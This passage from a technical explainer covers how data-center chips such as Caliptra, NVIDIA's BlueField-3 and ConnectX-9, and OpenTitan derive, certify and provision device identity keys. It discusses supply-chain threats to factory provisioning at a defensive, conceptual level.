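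The draft also describes chips that store a private key instead of recomputing it at every boot. FIPS 140-3, the U.S. government standard for cryptographic modules, requires keys to come from an approved random bit generator, and some chips cannot restart that generator from the same seed each time. Such a chip can generate a key pair once, from inputs that include the values used to derive the CDI, and store it. It must then prevent changed firmware from using the stored private key. It can encrypt the private key with a second key that it recomputes from the same values, so that changed firmware gets the wrong decryption key. Alternatively, it can store an expected token and release the private key only to firmware that can calculate the same token. Unlike recomputing the key, both methods require tamper-resistant storage.

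### Caliptra's chain

Caliptra is the best-documented source of these certificates in data-center chips. It is a security processor that designers build into a larger chip, such as a server processor, network card or GPU, and its circuit design and firmware are open source. According to CHIPS Alliance (2025), the open-source hardware project that hosts the code, Caliptra occupies about a quarter of a square millimetre and produces its certificate chain in under 200 milliseconds.

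The chain has six levels. The *provisioner CA*, at the top, belongs to the chip's vendor and may consist of several certificates. The IDevID comes next, followed by the LDevID, an alias for the first firmware that the vendor can update, an alias for the runtime firmware, and a certificate from Caliptra's DICE Protection Environment (DPE), the isolated component that uses keys on behalf of other code.

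| Certificate | Who signs it | What its key depends on | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provisioner CA | The vendor | Nothing in the chip | The vendor decides |
| IDevID | Provisioner CA | The UDS | Until the end of 9999 |
| LDevID | Caliptra's read-only code, with the IDevID key | The UDS and field entropy | From 1 January 2023 to the end of 9999 |
| First-firmware alias | Caliptra's read-only code, with the LDevID key | The LDevID's CDI, the first firmware, the security state and the owner's key | Dates in the firmware manifest |
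| Runtime alias | The first firmware, with its alias key | The first firmware's CDI and the runtime firmware | Dates in the firmware manifest |
| DPE | The runtime firmware, with its alias key | Caliptra's secrets and the measurements behind the identity it represents | Set by a separate runtime specification |

The IDevID key does not depend on updatable firmware, so a firmware update cannot invalidate the factory certificate. Caliptra therefore avoids the problem with Layer 0 updates in the older DeviceID scheme. Only the read-only code may use the IDevID private key. This restriction is essential because the certificate allows the key to sign other certificates.

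Caliptra's LDevID does not quite fit the TCG's profile. The TCG wants an LDevID to lead back to the owner's CA, but in Caliptra the IDevID signs it, so it leads back to the vendor. An outsider who trusts the vendor but not the owner can therefore check it. It is local in the sense that the owner can obtain a new key by burning random bits into fuses. The owner can also issue its own certificate for the public key of the LDevID, the IDevID or the first-firmware alias. The field lists for Caliptra's certificates also omit the TCG's purpose identifiers, so a verifier that required them would probably reject the chain.

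The manifest dates in the two alias certificates are the same for every chip that runs the same firmware image. A vendor could use them to make a release expire, but the chip would not detect the expiry, so the verifier has to compare the dates with its own clock.

Caliptra's certificates contain much more about the first firmware than its hash. According to CHIPS Alliance, the certificate for that alias includes:

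- flags for a chip that is unprovisioned, still in manufacturing or open to debugging;
- the security version number of the firmware, and the number in the chip's fuses, which helps to block older releases;
- a hash of the chip's security settings, including whether someone has disabled the protection against old firmware;
- a hash of the firmware itself.

Both the vendor and the owner must sign Caliptra firmware. The settings include a hash of their firmware-signing keys, so a verifier can check which owner key the chip accepts. If a cloud company sold a used server and the new owner installed its own key, the alias key and the hash in the certificate would change.

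A verifier checks a chip by working down the certificate chain. It uses a vendor certificate that it already trusts to check the IDevID, which identifies the chip. It then checks the signature on the LDevID, compares the settings and hashes in the two alias certificates with its policy, and evaluates whatever the DPE certificate covers. Finally, it checks that the last key in the chain signed the nonce the verifier sent.

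### How Caliptra covers the rest of the chip

Caliptra measures its own firmware directly but relies on other components to report measurements of much of the other code on the chip. In the simpler of its two modes, the host chip's read-only code and firmware measure each new piece of code before running it and store the result in Caliptra. If a faulty loader stored the hash of one program and ran another, the false report would still carry a valid signature. In the second mode, new in version 2.0, Caliptra authorises the other firmware images itself.

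Caliptra can hold at most eight such measurements before its runtime firmware starts. If the host chip needs more, it must switch attestation off until the next full reset, because the attestation would otherwise silently omit some of the early code.

The last certificate lets the rest of the chip use Caliptra's identity. According to the Trusted Computing Group's *New computing specification secures sensitive information while enhancing device performance*, Caliptra uses the DPE specification to derive DICE identities for entities within the chip. One such entity is a component that answers SPDM requests.

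### Rebuilding the factory certificate

Caliptra can regenerate the four lower certificates itself, but not the IDevID certificate, because only the vendor's CA can sign that one. The chip must therefore be able to supply the original for the rest of its life. Storing the whole certificate in flash memory takes up space, and a fault or an attacker could erase it.

CHIPS Alliance recommends storing only the signature. Most of an IDevID certificate is the same for every chip of a model, so the vendor can put a template with the common parts in the firmware image. The chip can recompute its own public key from the UDS. Only the signature is both unique to the chip and impossible to recompute, and on the P-384 curve it consists of two 384-bit numbers, or 96 bytes, which can go into fuses. The chip then rebuilds the certificate in four steps:

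1. The host chip's firmware asks Caliptra for the IDevID public key.
2. It fills in the template with the public key, the key's identifier, the serial number and any other details unique to the device.
3. It reads the CA's signature from the fuses.
4. It gives both parts to Caliptra, which returns the complete certificate.

The serial number needs no storage either, because the chip derives it from the public key. Caliptra hashes the key with SHA-256, keeps 20 bytes, and changes two bits so that the number is always positive and never starts with a zero byte. Every certificate of a given type therefore has the same length, so the chip can write new values into fixed positions and doesn't need general-purpose code for certificates.

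A signature covers the exact bytes of the certificate, so one wrong character in the template makes the rebuilt certificate invalid. If a firmware update changed the template, every older chip that installed the update would be unable to use its factory certificate until the vendor restored the original text. A fixed start date is simpler than the time of signing, which the chip would have to store. A vendor with several CAs must also record which of them signed for each chip, and Caliptra reserves fuses that can help with this. It reserves none for the signature, so the designer of the host chip has to find space for it.

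Rebuilding the certificate does not let attackers forge an identity. Someone who alters the template or the stored signature can stop the chip from presenting a valid certificate, but cannot obtain a valid one for a different key.

Caliptra never reads the IDevID certificate. When it creates the LDevID certificate, it copies two details from separate fuses: the identifier of the IDevID key, which helps a verifier find the right signer, and the UEID, which includes a 128-bit serial number. The factory has to program these fuses correctly, because a wrong serial number would appear in the LDevID certificate and both alias certificates, each with a valid signature.

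### Who has committed to Caliptra

In its July 2025 specification, CHIPS Alliance reports that Google and Microsoft have committed to use Caliptra in chips they design for their own clouds, and that AMD has committed to use it in server products. The specification's statement names no specific models, so it does not establish which chips in use today contain Caliptra. A buyer would need the vendor to confirm whether a particular model does. The certificates would also offer a clue, since the specification puts the word "Caliptra" in the name fields of the certificate chain.

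NVIDIA is listed with AMD and Microsoft as a contributor to the Caliptra specification, but it is not among the companies that have committed to using it. Caliptra's intended scope includes GPUs and AI accelerators, although its developers gave server processors the highest priority.

### NVIDIA's network chips

NVIDIA has published a separate account of the certificates in two of its network products. NVIDIA's *ConnectX-9 Certificates* describes those in a network adapter, and NVIDIA's *BlueField-3 Certificates* those in a data-processing unit, a network card with processors of its own. Both chains have six levels, which NVIDIA numbers L1 to L6:

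| Level | When the device gets it | Where the device keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| L1 to L3 | With the device's software image | In the image |
| L4 | During manufacturing | In write-protected memory |
| L5 and L6 | At each boot | In internal memory that loses its contents without power |

The first three levels belong to NVIDIA's own certificate authorities. L4 seems to correspond to Caliptra's IDevID, since it is the only certificate the factory writes into the individual device. NVIDIA stores the whole certificate, whereas Caliptra's developers would have the chip rebuild it. Storing it whole uses more memory, but a later change to a template cannot damage it.

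The hardware root of trust and the privileged code that runs with it create L5 and L6. L5 contains a hash of the hardware configuration and the first updatable firmware, and L6 contains a hash of the runtime firmware. When a server requests the device's measurements over SPDM, the device signs them with L6's private key and can supply the whole certificate chain. The chain occupies the first of several SPDM certificate slots, and customers can install their own chains in others.

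NVIDIA's description is much less detailed than Caliptra's. It omits how the device derives the private keys for L4 to L6, how long the certificates are valid, and which settings count as hardware configuration. L5 combines those settings with the firmware in a single hash. If that hash does not match the expected value, a verifier cannot tell from it alone whether the cause is an open debug port, another setting or different firmware. The corresponding Caliptra certificate has a debug flag and separate hashes for the settings and the firmware.

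The two products also differ in a way that affects verification software. BlueField-3 follows an early TCG draft and puts its firmware hash under the number 2.23.133.5.4.1, which the TCG has since reserved for DiceTcbInfo. NVIDIA acknowledges the conflict. A program that expects the full DiceTcbInfo structure under that number may fail on a genuine BlueField-3 certificate.

The TCG anticipated this kind of problem, without naming any company. Vendors whose older products use the number in their own way must tell verifiers how to recognise those products, for example by the organisation name of the certificate's issuer. For new products, the TCG recommends that these vendors use an alternative number, 2.23.133.5.4.1.1, with the same contents as DiceTcbInfo. ConnectX-9 uses that number, but NVIDIA describes the contents only as a firmware hash, so it is unclear whether the device follows the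 full format.

### NVIDIA's external roots of trust and its GPUs

NVIDIA also makes *external roots of trust*, security components separate from the chip they help to protect. NVIDIA's *eRoT (External Root of Trust)* (2026) states that all of them carry certificate chains that lead to an NVIDIA root and comply with the TCG's DICE standards. Unlike the two network products, these components do not support attestation certificates from other issuers. A customer can still keep its own records of which components it owns, but any verifier that relies on the attestation certificates has to trust NVIDIA's root.

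An external root of trust has its own key, so a valid signature identifies that component and not necessarily the processor next to it. If someone moved a GPU to another board, the external component's identity would stay with the original board. To identify the GPU, a verifier needs either a key inside the GPU or trustworthy evidence that the two parts belong together.

None of these three descriptions covers the certificate chain inside an NVIDIA GPU, which may be laid out differently from the chains in the network products. To compare a GPU with Caliptra, a verifier would need to know which secret the GPU's factory-certified key is derived from, whether a firmware update can change that key, how long each certificate is valid, and whether the last certificate in the chain shows that someone has unlocked the chip for debugging.

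## How each chip gets its own secret

Because every DICE key is derived from the UDS, the factory has to give each chip a secret that no other chip has and nobody keeps a copy of. The secret can come from a machine outside the chip, a random number generator inside it, or tiny accidental differences between chips. Engineers call a circuit that uses those differences a *physically unclonable function* (PUF).

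| Source | What enters the chip | Who could see the secret | What the chip stores | How it typically fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injection | A random number from an HSM or similar machine | The machine, and everything between it and the chip | The number, in fuses | Someone keeps a copy, or two chips get the same number |
| On-chip generation | A command to generate | Hardware and code inside the chip | The number, in fuses | The generator is less random than it looks |
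| PUF | A command to take a first reading | The reading circuit, and anyone who can use its test interface | Correction data, but not the secret | A later reading differs too much, so the chip derives the wrong secret |

Caliptra 2 can obtain its secret by injection or on-chip generation, and it can use a PUF to protect the result.

### Injection

For Caliptra, the injected value is a 512-bit random number that CHIPS Alliance calls the UDS seed. An HSM or another machine chosen by the chip maker generates it and pushes it into the chip's fuse controller, so one carefully tested generator can serve a whole production line. In one scheme in Google's DICE profile, a controlled facility generates each UDS and its certificate in advance. The factory only installs them, so it needs no certificate authority on site.

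Google requires the facility not to retain the UDS values and the factory to destroy its source copy. Nobody can confirm this by examining a chip, because keeping a copy of its value leaves no trace on it. At 64 bytes each, the seeds of ten million chips take up 640 megabytes, which fits on a memory card.

A blank chip has no key yet, so encryption can protect the secrets only as far as the factory. In a procedure Google publishes for provisioning OpenTitan chips, the provisioning service encrypts the secrets it sends to an appliance in the factory, but each chip receives its unlock tokens in cleartext. These tokens work like passwords for changing the chip's state.

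Injection also allows the factory to burn the same secret into two chips. This could happen by accident, for example if a tester crashes and restarts from an earlier position in a list, or deliberately, if someone wants a second chip that passes for the first. Both chips would have the same IDevID key pair, so the certificate for one would also work for the other, and both would answer a challenge correctly. Google's profile forbids injecting the same value into more than one device, but this protection depends on the factory following the rule. CHIPS Alliance advises vendors to ask whether the equipment that injects seeds could put the same one into several devices, and whether it could reveal the UDS.

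### On-chip generation

With on-chip generation, the tester never handles the secret. Caliptra offers this in the newer of its two modes. The simpler mode keeps the procedures of Caliptra 1, which relied on the chip maker to supply the seed. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, the specification of the read-only code, describes the process:

1. While the chip is in its manufacturing state, the tester sets a request bit through the test port.
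2. At the next reset, Caliptra's read-only code finds the request and draws 512 bits from the internal random number generator.
3. The code sends the number to the fuse controller, 32 or 64 bits at a time.
4. It then tells the fuse controller to compute a digest of that section of the fuses.
5. It reports success or failure to the tester, which completes the burning of the fuses.

The digest also locks the section. According to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide*, nobody can rewrite a locked section, but the owner of a retired chip can still erase the secret by burning every fuse in that section.

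A tester that could change the destination address in step 3 might divert the seed to memory it can read, so CHIPS Alliance wants chip makers to fix the address when they build Caliptra into their design. Registers that hold secrets should also clear themselves after one read, or when someone opens the chip for debugging.

OpenTitan fills some of its secret fuses in a similar way. Under its manufacturing test plan, the chip checks the health of its randomness source, generates the seeds for its flash and memory encryption keys, and locks the fuses that hold them.

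The factory can no longer copy the seed in transit or choose it, but the seed's security now depends on the generator. A hardware generator processes physical noise into random bits. Caliptra's open-source design includes the processing, but the chip maker has to supply the noise source, so reviewing all of Caliptra's published code does not cover the part that produces the randomness.

Caliptra runs two tests for obvious faults in the noise. By default, the first fails if any wire from the source repeats the same bit 41 times in a row, which a perfectly random wire would do about once in a trillion attempts. The second counts ones, with default limits of 512 and 1,536. These limits make sense if the test counts the source's four wires together over 512 samples, or 2,048 bits. On that reading, the source passes if between a quarter and three quarters of its bits are ones.

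These tests can catch a broken wire or a heavily biased source, but they cannot establish that the bits are unpredictable. A source that alternated between 0 and 1 forever would pass both. A dishonest designer could also compute the bits from the chip's serial number and a private key. Those bits would pass every statistical test for randomness, but the designer could recompute any chip's secret from its serial number.

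The chip maker can also change the test limits, and a bypass mode skips the usual processing so engineers can study the raw noise. If a factory left the bypass on while generating seeds, any bias in the noise could pass into them. The read-only code locks these settings in production mode, but the chip already has its seed by then.

### Ten million chips and a weak generator

How often will two chips get the same secret by chance? With *n* chips there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. If each secret has *b* truly random bits, any given pair matches with probability 1/2^*b*. The expected number of matching pairs is therefore

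`n(n − 1) / 2^(b+1)`

Ten million chips make about 5 × 10^13 pairs, which gives these results:

| Truly random bits | Possible secrets | Expected matching pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 1.3 × 10^154 | 4 × 10^−141 |
| 64 | 1.8 × 10^19 | 0.000003 |
| 48 | 2.8 × 10^14 | 0.18 |
| 40 | 1.1 × 10^12 | 45 |
| 32 | 4.3 × 10^9 | 11,600 |

With 512 random bits, a repeat is too unlikely to matter. But a generator can produce 512-bit numbers that contain far less than 512 bits of randomness, for example by expanding a short starting value. With 40 bits of real randomness, about 45 pairs of chips would share a secret, although every seed would look like a normal 512-bit number.

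A trial run would probably miss the fault. Among the first 10,000 chips, the chance that any two match is about 1 in 22,000, and the first match would typically appear only after about 1.3 million chips.

The fault endangers more than the 90 or so chips that share a secret with another chip. An attacker who understood it could compute the public key for each of the 1.1 trillion possible secrets and compare the results with the certificates of real chips. At a million keys per second, this would take about 13 days and reveal the private key of every chip in the fleet. Defective generators have produced weak keys in real products, so manufacturers also need ways to find such keys after they have been generated.

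### The key built into the chip design

At each cold boot, Caliptra's hardware produces the UDS by decrypting the number in its fuses with a 256-bit *obfuscation key*. According to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Integration Specification*, the chip maker should ideally wire this key into the circuit just before sending the design to the foundry, and must keep it secret. The hardware reads the key once after power-on and clears it after use. The chip maker must also leave the circuits that hold the key out of the scan chain, which testers use to read the state of a chip's internal circuits.

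The factory procedures write the random number to the fuses unencrypted, whether it comes from an HSM or from the chip itself. The hardware later treats the stored value as if it were encrypted, so a machine that injects seeds cannot derive the UDS without the obfuscation key.

The simplest form of obfuscation key is the same in every chip of a product class. An attacker who steals the factory's list of seeds, reads the fuses under a microscope, or intercepts the seed on its way from the fuses to Caliptra still needs this key to compute a chip's identity keys. OpenTitan's *Theory of Operation* describes a similar safeguard, a built-in constant that scrambles the unlock tokens so that a breach of the fuses does not automatically expose them.

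A class-wide key offers much less protection against the chip's designer, who has the key, or the foundry, which receives the circuit containing it. An outsider can also buy one chip and take it apart to extract the key. CHIPS Alliance expects any secret built into the design to lose all its value within several quarters, because an attacker in the supply chain can destroy one chip to get the key, and the loss of a single part won't raise an alarm. The chip maker can't change the key in chips it has already sold.

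If the class key leaks, the secrecy of each UDS depends on the fuses alone. CHIPS Alliance wants chip makers to shield the fuses so well that reading them ruins the chip. The thief then has only the identity of a ruined chip and has to slip a counterfeit into the supply chain to use it. Extraction that leaves the chip working is worse, because the chip can continue to its buyer while the thief keeps the secret. Someone in the supply chain has almost unlimited time to try this with *glitches*, brief disturbances of a chip's voltage or clock that can make it skip a security check. CHIPS Alliance therefore gives the highest priority to countermeasures against non-destructive extraction.

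The class key also doesn't prevent duplicate secrets, because two chips of the same class that receive the same seed will decrypt it with the same key and get the same UDS. CHIPS Alliance lists the class key as a protection against factories that plant false seeds, but this is true only in that a factory without the key cannot choose a seed that leads to a UDS it knows. The factory can still burn the same seed into two chips. If it forgot to burn the seeds, every chip in the class would decrypt the same blank fuses and get the same UDS.

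A different obfuscation key in each chip would solve these problems. The same seed would then give each chip a different UDS, and a stolen list of seeds would be useless even to someone who had taken another chip apart. It would also protect a fleet whose random number generator was weak, since an attacker who tried all 2^40 seeds would still need each chip's 256-bit key. CHIPS Alliance prefers this option and names a PUF as the way to get such a key.

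### Secrets from manufacturing variation

No two transistors are exactly alike. One common kind of physically unclonable function (PUF) uses these differences in ordinary static memory. Each memory cell has two matched halves that push against each other, and when the power comes on, the slightly stronger half determines whether the cell starts as a 0 or a 1. Most cells start the same way nearly every time on one chip, but the pattern differs from chip to chip. A circuit can read the pattern at startup, turn it into a secret, and erase it. An attacker who examines the chip under a microscope while the power is off won't find a stored key.

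Some cells, however, are almost evenly balanced, and their values can change with temperature, supply voltage or age. A cryptographic key has to be exactly right, so the chip needs error correction. In a simple scheme, the factory triggers a first reading, called *enrolment*. The chip generates a random key, assigns a group of cells to each key bit, and stores whether each cell's value matches its key bit. At later startups, the chip combines each cell's new value with the stored result to get an estimate of the key bit, then uses the majority estimate from each group.

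Suppose, purely for illustration, that one cell in 20 differs from its enrolment value at any startup and that the errors are independent. The figures for a 256-bit key would then be:

| Cells per key bit | Cells in total | Chance of a wrong key at one startup | Expected failures when ten million chips start once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 256 | 99.9998% | Almost all |
| 15 | 3,840 | 1 in 21,000 | About 470 |
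| 31 | 7,936 | 1 in 18 billion | 0.0006 |

More efficient codes need fewer cells but are just as sensitive to the error rate. A failure rate that looks excellent on a test bench can still disable hundreds of machines in a large fleet. Real errors may also cluster, for example when a whole rack runs hot. A buyer should therefore ask the maker for error rates measured over the full range of temperature and voltage and on artificially aged chips, because an average at room temperature is a poor guide to the worst case.

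If a PUF supplies Caliptra's obfuscation key, a single wrong bit in that key gives the chip the wrong UDS. None of the chip's keys would then match its factory certificate, so a verifier would not recognize it. Restarting may help if the error was temporary. Fuse errors can cause the same failure, because one changed bit in the seed also changes every key. CHIPS Alliance asks chip makers to guard against fuse errors with redundant fuses or error-correcting codes.

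The correction data can weaken the secret too. In the majority scheme, the stored notes are harmless only if the cells are equally likely to start as 0 or 1. If 70 percent of them start as 1, most notes will be "equal" when the key bit is 1 and "different" when it is 0. With 31 cells per bit, someone who sees only the notes could guess each key bit correctly about 99 times in 100. Someone who can alter the notes may also learn about the key by changing a few at a time and watching whether the chip still starts normally. Good designs remove the bias before enrolment and check that nobody has changed the notes.

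CHIPS Alliance has not settled where to keep this data for Caliptra. It has sketched an option in which a chip receives PUF data from outside at startup, such as from flash memory or the controller that manages the server. Caliptra would have to include a hash of the data in its measurements. CHIPS Alliance is still analysing the effects on security and operations, and may change or remove the option.

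The word "unclonable" refers only to the silicon. It would be extremely hard to manufacture a second chip with the same pattern of cells, but the pattern produces an ordinary digital key, and anyone who obtains that key from the running chip can use it anywhere. A factory that can read the raw cells during enrolment can also record them, so the chip should permanently disable the interface for reading them afterwards.

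### Mixing two sources

A chip maker does not have to rely on a single source. In two of the three provisioning schemes in Google's profile, the chip combines at least 256 bits of internal randomness, from a PUF or its own generator, with at least 256 bits that the factory injects:

`UDS = KDF(internal, external)`

The chip keeps both parts and computes the UDS from them at every boot. A factory that saves a copy of the external part still lacks the internal one. If the factory injects the same external value into every chip, the internal part still makes each UDS different. If the internal generator is weak, a random and secret external part still prevents the UDS from being repeated or guessed.

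The protection fails if both sources are bad. A factory that recorded the external values and knew the internal generator had only 40 bits of randomness could search for each chip's secret in the way described above. Testing the finished UDS would not reveal the problem, because the output of a KDF looks random whatever goes into it. The maker therefore has to test each source separately, before the chip mixes them.

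Caliptra can achieve much the same effect when a PUF provides the obfuscation key, because the UDS then depends on both the seed in the fuses and the physical variations in the chip's silicon.

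## How a key is certified on the production line

A chip that has its own secret can derive its IDevID key pair, but the factory still has to read out the public key, obtain a certificate for it, and close the ports used in the process. A contractor often owns the building, machines and network used for this work.

CHIPS Alliance publishes a guide to this process for Caliptra Subsystem, the newer form of Caliptra that includes its own fuse controller and a second processor for the chip maker's firmware. The guide is only advice, so a chip with the Caliptra name may have gone through a different process.

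### Lifecycle states

Engineers need full access to a chip while they test it, but the same access would later let them read its secrets. Caliptra therefore has *lifecycle states*, which determine which test and debug ports work. A circuit called the lifecycle controller changes the state and records it in fuses. These are the main states on the way to a finished chip:

| State | Open ports | Fuses to burn in this state |
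|---|---|---|
| Raw | Lifecycle controller only | None |
| TestUnlocked | Both processors and the circuits for hardware tests | Test data and the tokens for later state changes |
| TestLocked | Lifecycle controller only | None |
| Manuf | Lifecycle controller, and a chip-level port if the chip maker allows it | UDS seed, serial number, hashes of the firmware-signing keys and of the keys that can authorise debugging |
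| Prod | Lifecycle controller; others only after someone presents a valid signature | Field entropy, security version numbers, revoked firmware keys |

The life cycle has eight TestUnlocked and eight TestLocked states, so the chip maker can open and close a chip several times as it moves between test sites. Some state changes require a 16-byte token that the factory burned into the fuses earlier. A Raw chip has blank fuses, so the designer wires its token into the circuit. According to OpenTitan's *Device Life Cycle*, the equivalent token in OpenTitan is the same in every chip, which makes it easy to leak, but a Raw chip has no secrets to steal.

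CHIPS Alliance's guide is inconsistent about debug access in the Manuf state. Its text describes access as open again, but its table of access rights shows both processors' debug ports closed. The CHIPS Alliance specification for Caliptra supports the table, because it requires debugging to be off while the factory provisions the chip.

If a finished chip could return to TestUnlocked, a thief could try to read its secrets through the test ports. Storing the lifecycle state in fuses prevents this because a burned bit cannot become blank again. *Provisioning Flows for Caliptra Subsystem*, a slide deck by Trippel, Munjal and colleagues at Google and Microsoft, describes the state as a 48-byte counter that can only go up. An attacker could still try to burn extra bits to reach an undefined state. OpenTitan, whose lifecycle controller is the basis for Caliptra's, treats every undefined pattern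 as invalid and disables the chip. It also keeps the valid patterns secret and lets only the lifecycle controller read or write these fuses.

Manufacturers need to examine faulty chips that customers send back. OpenTitan and Caliptra both have a state for this, called RMA (return material authorization), which permanently reopens the test and debug ports. In OpenTitan, moving a chip from production to RMA requires a token unique to that chip, and the hardware first erases the owner's data. It also mixes the lifecycle state into the chip's keys, so a chip in RMA cannot recreate the keys it used in production. Otherwise, the manufacturer could put a customer's chip into RMA and impersonate the customer. Caliptra clears its secrets before the debug port opens.

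Caliptra allows temporary debugging of a chip in production, with up to eight levels of access, for anyone who can sign with an authorised key. OpenTitan's developers rejected the idea as too dangerous because an outsider could take over the chip without its processor being able to detect it.

### From blank chip to certificate request

CHIPS Alliance describes the sequence as if one tester did everything after packaging, although a chip maker can spread the steps over several sites:

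1. The tester moves the chip from Raw to TestUnlocked and checks that its circuits work.
2. It burns the tokens for later state changes and runs more tests.
3. It moves the chip to Manuf.
4. It burns the remaining factory fuses and has the UDS seed installed.
5. It requests a *certificate signing request* (CSR) from Caliptra. This is a message that contains the chip's public key and asks a certificate authority to certify it.
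6. It forwards the CSR to an HSM.
7. The HSM checks the CSR and signs the certificate.
8. The tester can store the certificate in the chip's memory.
9. It moves the chip to Prod, or to a stricter variant called ProdEnd.

Most testing happens before step 4, so the chip has no identity secret while its ports are fully open. OpenTitan enforces this order in hardware by blocking storage of the chip's root secrets while the chip is in any test state. Testing first also saves work, because many defective chips fail before anyone certifies them.

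In step 5, the tester pauses Caliptra's startup, sets a request bit and lets the startup continue. Caliptra's read-only code derives the IDevID key pair from the UDS, puts the CSR in a small shared memory and sets a flag. The private key stays inside Caliptra. Once the flag is set, the tester reads the CSR and clears the request bit, which frees the shared memory for other parts of the chip.

The certificate signing request uses the common PKCS#10 format, which includes a signature made with the private key that matches the public key in the request. This stops people from requesting certificates for keys they don't hold.

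Caliptra 2 goes through the procedure for two key pairs, one using the P-384 curve and the other using ML-DSA-87, a newer signature scheme meant to resist quantum computers. The authority's signature is 96 bytes on the first certificate and 4,627 bytes on the second. Storing the larger signature in fuses would take about 37,000 of them, so chip makers will probably prefer flash memory. CHIPS Alliance also allows them to keep the signatures in an outside service that the chip can reach.

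A mistake at this stage could leave a chip with a certificate that never matches its key. OpenTitan's procedure therefore ends with a test in which the chip derives its identity key again, compares it with the certificate and reports the result.

The certificate also contains hashes of fuse settings, some of which the factory burns only after the certificate exists. OpenTitan's *ft_personalize.c*, the program that runs on the chip during this stage, calculates those hashes from the expected values. It compares the hashes with the real fuses just before locking the fuses, and again afterwards.

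### Telling a chip from an impostor

The HSM in step 7 receives a message over a network, which does not prove that a chip sent it. Sending a fraudulent request is much easier than extracting a secret from silicon. Someone with a laptop on the factory network could generate a key pair, write a CSR with a plausible serial number, sign it and send it to the HSM. The signature would be valid because the impostor holds the private key. If the authority issued the certificate, the impostor would have the identity of a chip that does not exist and could install it on any number of computers.

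CHIPS Alliance acknowledges that Caliptra 1.0 does not by itself stop an attacker positioned between the chip and the HSM from replacing the chip's CSR with their own. The specification advises chip makers to study every component on that path, but does not cover the security of factory operations. In practice, the certificates depended on locked rooms, isolated networks and honest staff. Network isolation blocks outsiders, but not the contractor's employees or malware already on the tester.

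Version 2 adds an HMAC to the CSR, which Caliptra computes over the request with a secret key. The tester forwards both to the HSM, which recomputes the HMAC with its own copy of the key and signs the certificate only if the two HMACs match. A tester that substituted another public key could not produce the right HMAC for it. The HSM has to make the comparison itself, because if the tester did it and reported success, anyone who controlled the tester could approve a false request.

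The HMAC shows that the request came from a holder of the HMAC key and that nobody changed it on the way. It does not protect against a machine that injected the UDS seed, kept a copy and also had the obfuscation key. The chip's request would be genuine, but a thief with the seed and the obfuscation key would already have the matching private key. The HMAC also does not show that the chip passed its tests.

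### Who holds the HMAC key

The same key makes and checks an HMAC, so at least the chip and the HSM must have it. The HSM's copy adds little risk, since anyone who controls the HSM can make it certify false keys anyway. It matters more who else has the HMAC key, but CHIPS Alliance's provisioning guide does not specify this or where the key comes from.

A chip maker could wire the key into the circuit, which would make it available as soon as the chip has power. But the key would then have the same weaknesses as a class-wide obfuscation key. Anyone who stole it from the designer, the foundry or a dismantled chip, and who could connect to the HSM, could obtain certificates for as long as the factory made that design.

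Alternatively, the factory could burn a different HMAC key into each chip or batch at an earlier stage, so that a leak would affect fewer chips. However, the machine that installs the key would have access to it, and someone would have to deliver a matching copy to the HSM. The chip maker would also have to keep the key from whoever runs the later stage, or the HMAC would prove nothing about that party.

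A buyer who knows only that a chip's CSR was authenticated can't tell whether an impostor would have needed to break into one company or several.

### OpenTitan's separation of the two factories

OpenTitan's provisioning procedure, described in *Device Provisioning*, assumes that neither the foundry nor the packaging and test contractor can protect the chips' secrets or the keys that sign certificates. On the factory floor, secrets are entrusted only to the chip itself and a *provisioning appliance*, a server that has an HSM and runs only signed software. The contractor's tester carries messages between them. Google's *Fabrication begins for production OpenTitan silicon* (2025) reports that production chips went into fabrication that February.

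The appliance can recognise a chip only if the two share a secret before the chip reaches the packaging contractor. OpenTitan's provisioning document calls the method an "authentication function" but does not give its details. Other parts of the project suggest how it works. The test file *test_wafer_auth_secret.h* defines a 32-byte "wafer authentication secret" in flash memory. In the manufacturing test plan, the tester writes 32 bytes to an isolated part of the flash early in production, then confirms that it cannot read them back.

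On that reading, a chip goes through these steps:

1. While the chip is still part of a wafer, a tester writes a device identifier, the tokens for later state changes and the wafer secret.
2. The tester can lock the chip, which then travels to the packaging contractor.
3. The contractor tests the packaged chip and moves it to the production state.
4. The contractor loads provisioning software, which the chip runs only if it has a valid signature from the chip's designer.
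5. The software generates the chip's identity secrets and sends out the public key and device identifier, with an authentication code computed from the wafer secret.
6. The appliance checks the code, signs a certificate, and returns it with a code of its own.
7. The chip checks that code and stores the certificate.

The chip's lifecycle states prevent the contractor from reading the wafer secret. In a test state, the contractor can run its own programs, but the hardware blocks them from reading the secret. In the production state, software can read the secret, but only signed software can run and the debug ports are closed.

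OpenTitan's *Identities and Root Keys* describes the device identifier as a 256-bit number, unique to each chip, that also helps the factory track chips. In the provisioning design, a cloud service sends the appliance an encrypted list of these identifiers. If the appliance issues only one certificate per identifier, a forger must use the identifier of a real chip, and that chip's own request will then fail and may raise an alarm. A careful forger would choose a chip that had failed its tests, so the designer also needs reliable records of rejected chips.

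OpenTitan supports a second procedure, in which the appliance generates the chip's secrets and injects them. The chip first creates a temporary key pair and sends the public key with an authentication code. The appliance then encrypts the secrets so that only this chip can read them. In the published description, the tester has the appliance check the code and stops if the check fails. Because the contractor controls the tester, the procedure is safe only if the appliance also stops when the check fails. Otherwise, a dishonest contractor could use the tester to submit a different temporary key and receive a new chip's secrets.

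The main routine in *ft_personalize.c* exports the unsigned certificate without computing an authentication code. Just before the export, it calls a function that a manufacturer can supply, which has access to the flash memory and the outgoing data. A manufacturer could add the authentication code there, but the provisioning document doesn't establish what a particular factory does, so a customer would have to ask.

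### If the foundry and the packager work together

An impostor needs both the wafer secret and a connection to the appliance. Whoever tests the wafers handles the secret but has no connection to the appliance, while the packaging contractor has only the connection. Together, they could compute a valid authentication code for any public key, and the appliance would certify it. OpenTitan explicitly assumes that the foundry does not collude with the packaging contractor to attack the authentication function. It says it has considered some mitigations but does not describe them.

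The assumption that the two companies won't collude can fail without any agreement between them. One employee at each site could be enough, or an intruder who broke into both networks without either company's knowledge. The assumption also fails if one company does both jobs. Chowdhury, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), all from Intel, describe a production flow in which the packaging and test contractor sorts and tests the separate dies and later carries out the final tests. If such a contractor also wrote the wafer secrets, it would have everything an impostor needs. A customer should therefore ask who ran the wafer tester and what records it kept, because the names of the foundry and the packager alone don't answer that.

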